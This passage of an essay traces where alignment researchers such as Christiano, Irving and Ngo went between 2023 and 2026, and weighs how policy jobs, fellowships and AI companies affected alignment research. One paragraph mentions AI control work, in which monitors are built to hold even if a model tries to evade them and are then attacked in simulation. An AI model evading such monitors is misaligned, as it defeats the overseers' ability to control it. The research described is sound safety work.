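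The earlier illustrative calculation used values from 0.25 to 0.8 for the chance that no equally good candidate would have filled the place a person left. The hiring evidence supports 0.25, or perhaps less, for most beginners, but 0.8 is more reasonable for experienced researchers who can supervise others.

Losing juniors to policy would cause a shortage of mentors later only if their places stayed empty or went to people with less potential. If a team can train three juniors and one chooses policy, the person who takes the third place may be just as likely to become a good mentor. The long-term loss would be larger if policy attracted the most promising juniors, but none of these surveys or interviews compared the people who chose policy with those who stayed.

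If an experienced researcher moves to policy just as they become able to train others, alignment research could lose more than if several beginners had never joined.

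## 2023–2026: where alignment researchers went

Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, senior researchers of the kind alignment teams find hardest to replace, both started government jobs in April 2024. Richard Ngo had made a similar move three years earlier, from safety research at DeepMind to the governance team at OpenAI. 80,000 Hours moved policy to the top of its list in August 2024, too late to have influenced any of these decisions.

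Their careers are easy to follow because all three are well known. A less prominent researcher who took a job at a think tank would have left few traces, so these cases can't show how common such moves were.

### Christiano: theory, testing, oversight

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers use the ratings to train it. He then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to work on alignment theory and started the model-testing work that later became METR.

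In 2024 Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024) describes the job as designing and running tests of the most capable models, mainly for abilities that matter to national security, and advising on how to reduce the risks. This was technical work, but most of it was not alignment research in the narrow sense, because testing whether a model can explain how to attack a power grid does not make the model more likely to refuse.

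ARC carried on. According to Transformer, its head is now Jacob Hilton, who was a researcher at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023. But the field lost whatever theory Christiano would have worked on himself. That may be a large loss, since the MATS team used him as an example of the rare researchers who start new lines of work.

The government has since renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Christiano is now a senior adviser there. He has also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and its safety and security committee. He joined the government to test models, but according to the foundation, he will take no part as a government adviser in model evaluations or in anything to do with OpenAI.

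### Irving: two years away

Irving had led alignment teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI). He gave two main reasons for the move in *Why I joined AISI*. He thought safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI, so governments needed to understand the risks well enough to help developers coordinate. He also thought that every part of AI safety needed more people, but that technical work close to policy needed them most, especially senior people.

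Locke had used much the same argument against Levin in 2022, but Irving was a leading alignment researcher deciding about his own career. He asked many people for advice, and all but one favoured AISI. He wrote that it would be bad if all technical safety researchers worked close to policy, but that a few more of them should.

He was also drawn to government for a more personal reason, which was relief at leaving a company. Safety work inside a company also speeds up AI, and this made him uneasy, although he thought the benefits often outweighed the harm.

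At first, about 80% of his technical advice concerned safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end, his focus had moved to alignment, but that made up only 20% of his advice, and he spread the rest across most of the institute's research teams. AISI also studied AI control, which covers safeguards designed to work even if a model tries to evade them. No company had such safeguards when the research began, so AISI simulated them and attacked the simulations. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind.

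When Irving left DeepMind, he believed he was setting technical safety research aside to advise on policy. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he called this belief "a bad take". He had assumed that most of the research he cared about needed a company's models and computing power, but he found that outsiders could do much more than he had expected.

He left AISI in 2026 because his family was moving back to California, and he returned to alignment research. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a small alignment theory group, had started a non-profit called Sequent. It was soon renamed Resolution and aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Two of its other founders, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from AISI, and more AISI researchers are joining them.

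Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is $108 million up front and another $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The grant took six weeks to arrange, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

So alignment research lost part of Irving's time for about two years and then got him back, along with several colleagues and a much larger budget. His time in government doesn't deserve all the credit, since a researcher with his reputation could probably have raised money without it. But by his own account, he underestimated independent research while at DeepMind and would not have seen the point. He has also kept his views on policy. When 80,000 Hours asked him when the world should slow AI development, he said the right moment had already passed.

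### Ngo, and a job that Burns did not get

Ngo never entirely stopped doing alignment research. In AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), an interview from his time on OpenAI's governance team, he said he was hiring for a group he led there and told listeners to follow his research on the Alignment Forum. He had also designed a course on alignment, in which small groups met weekly for a couple of months, with a parallel course on governance. If even two or three students became alignment researchers because of the alignment course, the field gained more people than it lost when Ngo changed jobs.

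Richard Ngo resigned from OpenAI in November 2024. According to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, he told colleagues that the past year's events had made it harder to trust that his work there would benefit the world. He planned to do mostly independent research on governance and alignment. According to MATS's *Richard Ngo* page, he now studies how smaller agents combine into larger ones, and how the larger ones then change what the smaller ones want.

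In 2026 Richard Ngo accepted a research post at Resolution in agent foundations, the mathematical study of how systems with goals reason and make decisions. Resolution then withdrew the offer. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he writes that its leaders worried his public political opinions would make other researchers harder to hire. The withdrawn offer, rather than a policy job, kept him from rejoining an alignment team.

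Collin Burns also nearly moved from research into government. Burns had worked on safety at OpenAI and later left a research job at Anthropic. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the Trump administration first picked Burns to direct CAISI, but the job went to Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. Fall resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A researcher who leaves a secure alignment job for such a post may need another job within a year.

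### Governments that pay for alignment research

Taking a government job doesn't always mean leaving alignment research. Irving's colleagues at AISI included an alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project, a £30 million fund for outside research. OpenAI has promised the fund $7.5 million, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

As a rough calculation, suppose a researcher costs £150,000 a year, including computing. A £30 million fund would then pay for 200 years of one person's research. Suppose also that AISI took Irving away from alignment for two full years, which is an overstatement, and that each year of his work was worth ten years of an ordinary grant recipient's. Alignment would have lost the equivalent of 20 years of research, which the fund would make up for if a tenth of its money paid for work that nobody would otherwise have done.

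A tenth is harder than it sounds, because the money helps only if it reaches people who would not have worked on alignment anyway. Some recipients will be established alignment researchers who could have found another funder. The best recipient is probably a university mathematician or computer scientist who has never worked on alignment and would not have applied to a charity in Berkeley.

It is also unclear how much credit belongs to people who came from alignment research. A government could set up such a fund without hiring anyone like Irving, though it would need someone else to tell good alignment proposals from bad ones.

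AISI also trains people. Irving recommends it to early-career researchers because experienced research leaders can mentor them there, and a shortage of mentors holds back many alignment teams. He also thinks technical research at AISI has often shaped government decisions. In his first few days there, officials asked him to check the technical details of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies.

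CAISI, the American institute, does much less for alignment research than its British counterpart. It mainly tests models and works on standards, so a researcher who joins it is more likely to move away from alignment. The two institutes can therefore have opposite effects on alignment research, even though both would count as policy employers.

Several alignment researchers have since left AISI, a government body, for Resolution, a non-profit that pays well above the usual non-profit and academic rates. Higher pay can therefore draw people out of policy work as well as into it.

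### MIRI: the work changed more than the people

In 2024 the alignment research group MIRI announced that public communication and policy change were now its top priority. Its leaders had already lost confidence in alignment research, but they had become somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt development of the most advanced AI for a long time.

A reader who commented on the announcement by MIRI (2024) asked whether campaigning might need quite different skills, since MIRI had presumably recruited its staff for their technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment.

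MIRI's Agent Foundations team did not take up the organisation's new work in communications and technical AI governance, and left at the end of June 2024 to continue its own work independently. MIRI hired other people for the new work. *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) described a growing communications team and a new technical AI governance group that was looking for researchers and writers. Harlan Stewart had just joined the communications team, after teaching mathematics and programming and doing research at another organisation, AI Impacts.

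The Agent Foundations researchers lost time and salaries because of the change. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), one of them wrote that discussions about the team's future, and then job and grant applications, had taken up much of the first half of the year. More than a month after losing the job, the researcher had no funding but was going back to research anyway.

So alignment research did lose something from MIRI's move, although the people affected wanted to stay in the field. They needed a new employer or a grant, and 2024 was a poor year to look for either because funding for core technical research seems to have fallen. A headcount might have recorded them as leaving the field simply because they were no longer on an organisation's staff page.

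### What fellowship alumni did

Fellowship data cover more people than a few famous careers do. According to the April 2026 review of hiring, MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety and 10% founded an AI safety organisation. A separate compilation covering several technical and governance programmes also came to around 80%, though the person who compiled it gave several reasons to doubt the number.

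The 80% figure combines technical and policy jobs, both at AI companies and elsewhere, so it could include an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, someone who tests models for a government and someone who writes briefings for a senator. Only about a tenth of the MATS programme is on governance, so most of the 80% presumably do technical work, but the figure would be the same if many had moved from technical work to policy.

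In a hypothetical group of 100 MATS alumni, ten trained in governance and 90 in technical research. Eighty stay in AI safety, including all ten from governance. If nobody switches fields, 70 do technical research. If 20 of those 70 take policy jobs instead, only 50 remain in research, but MATS can still report that 80% of its alumni stayed in AI safety.

Alumni of such a selective programme are also weak evidence about everyone else interested in AI safety. MATS picks people who already want to work in the field and seem likely to succeed, and many of them would have found a job in it without the programme. Having MATS on their CVs then makes employers more willing to hire them. A person with similar skills who was not selected might have gone into policy or given up on AI safety, and would not appear in the figures.

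The best comparison would be with applicants whom MATS narrowly rejected. Luck seems to matter a lot near the cut-off, so the two groups should have been fairly similar at the start. If far more of the rejected applicants than the accepted ones ended up in policy, that would suggest a shortage of alignment places pushed people there. If equal numbers did, the attraction of policy itself would be a better explanation.

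Past MATS fellows are a poor guide even to present ones. The programme began as a side project of students linked to a Stanford research initiative and received its first grant, of $250,000, in 2019, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025). It has also become much harder to get into since 2022. The reviewer doubted that other fellowships keep many more than 80% of their fellows in AI safety, and thought short or remote ones may well keep fewer.

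### The pull of AI companies

The leading AI companies probably attracted most technical people more than policy did. According to Transformer, OpenAI pays its median technical employee about five times the average doctoral stipend in computer science. Many researchers also feel they have to join a company to study the best models, although some employees say they get little more access than academics do. Even Resolution, which has $160 million, says it can't match the shares that companies offer.

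A researcher who joins a company to work on alignment remains in the field. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, resigned in May 2024 and complained that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He then co-led a similar team at Anthropic. Miles Brundage, who had written the 2017 guide to AI policy careers, also left OpenAI that year and planned to become an independent voice on policy, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. Although both were willing to leave OpenAI, neither changed fields.

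By November 2024, Transformer had listed 13 safety-minded people, including Ngo, who had left OpenAI. That is a lot of experienced people leaving their jobs in a field of several hundred. Some of them already worked in policy, so the list does not show 13 researchers looking for a new career.

Companies can also take people away from alignment without anybody changing jobs. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) argues that alignment researchers did a great deal to make AI more capable, often while they believed they were making it safer. His main example is ChatGPT. Christiano, Irving and Leike each had a theory of how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves, but much of their engineering went into RLHF, which made language models more useful.

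Hilton and at least two other researchers motivated by alignment then worked on WebGPT, a project to let a model browse the internet. One argument for the project was that a model able to look things up would be more honest. As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code.

Some people at the companies and elsewhere also argued that faster AI progress would be safer. They thought if researchers held back now, unused computing power and easy improvements would pile up, and AI might later advance dangerously fast when somebody used them all at once. Ngo objects that people applied this reasoning to whichever part of AI they wanted to speed up, and assumed that a shortage of something else would slow progress later.

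Before Ngo wrote his post, Christiano had defended his work on RLHF by arguing that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. Ngo answers with an OpenAI result, in which people preferred answers from a small model trained with human feedback to answers from a model more than 100 times larger trained on examples. This is good evidence that RLHF made models more useful, but weaker evidence that AI would be far behind without alignment researchers, because other engineers might have developed RLHF a little later.

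Commenters on *What just happened?* raised other objections. One suggested that making AI more capable was easier than aligning it, so the researchers may not have had a much better option. Another thought Anthropic had done more good alignment research than whichever company would have taken its place, and that it would probably support efforts to pause AI development.

Ngo doesn't claim to know that faster progress was bad for the world. But if he is even partly right about how company researchers spent their time, the size of company safety teams overstates how much alignment research they do. Alignment research may therefore lose less than the job title suggests when an engineer leaves such a team for a policy job. The moves by Christiano, Irving and Ngo involved three people. WebGPT alone occupied as many alignment-minded researchers, although one of them, Hilton, went on to run ARC.

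More people left the companies in 2026. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged staff who put safety first to leave the frontier AI companies.

Researchers who take Bengio's advice don't have to go into policy. Coefficient Giving believes that many company employees could do more good by starting their own projects, and it has launched Project Tailwind to find and fund them. Resolution is also hiring. It stayed outside the companies partly so it could speak loudly if it found only evidence that alignment is very hard, and partly because it thinks their safety teams have settled on too few approaches.

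These openings suit experienced people best. Resolution does not currently plan to hire researchers who still need much mentoring, and it admits that this could leave those researchers with fewer opportunities. A junior engineer who leaves an AI company may therefore find a job in technical governance sooner than one in alignment research.
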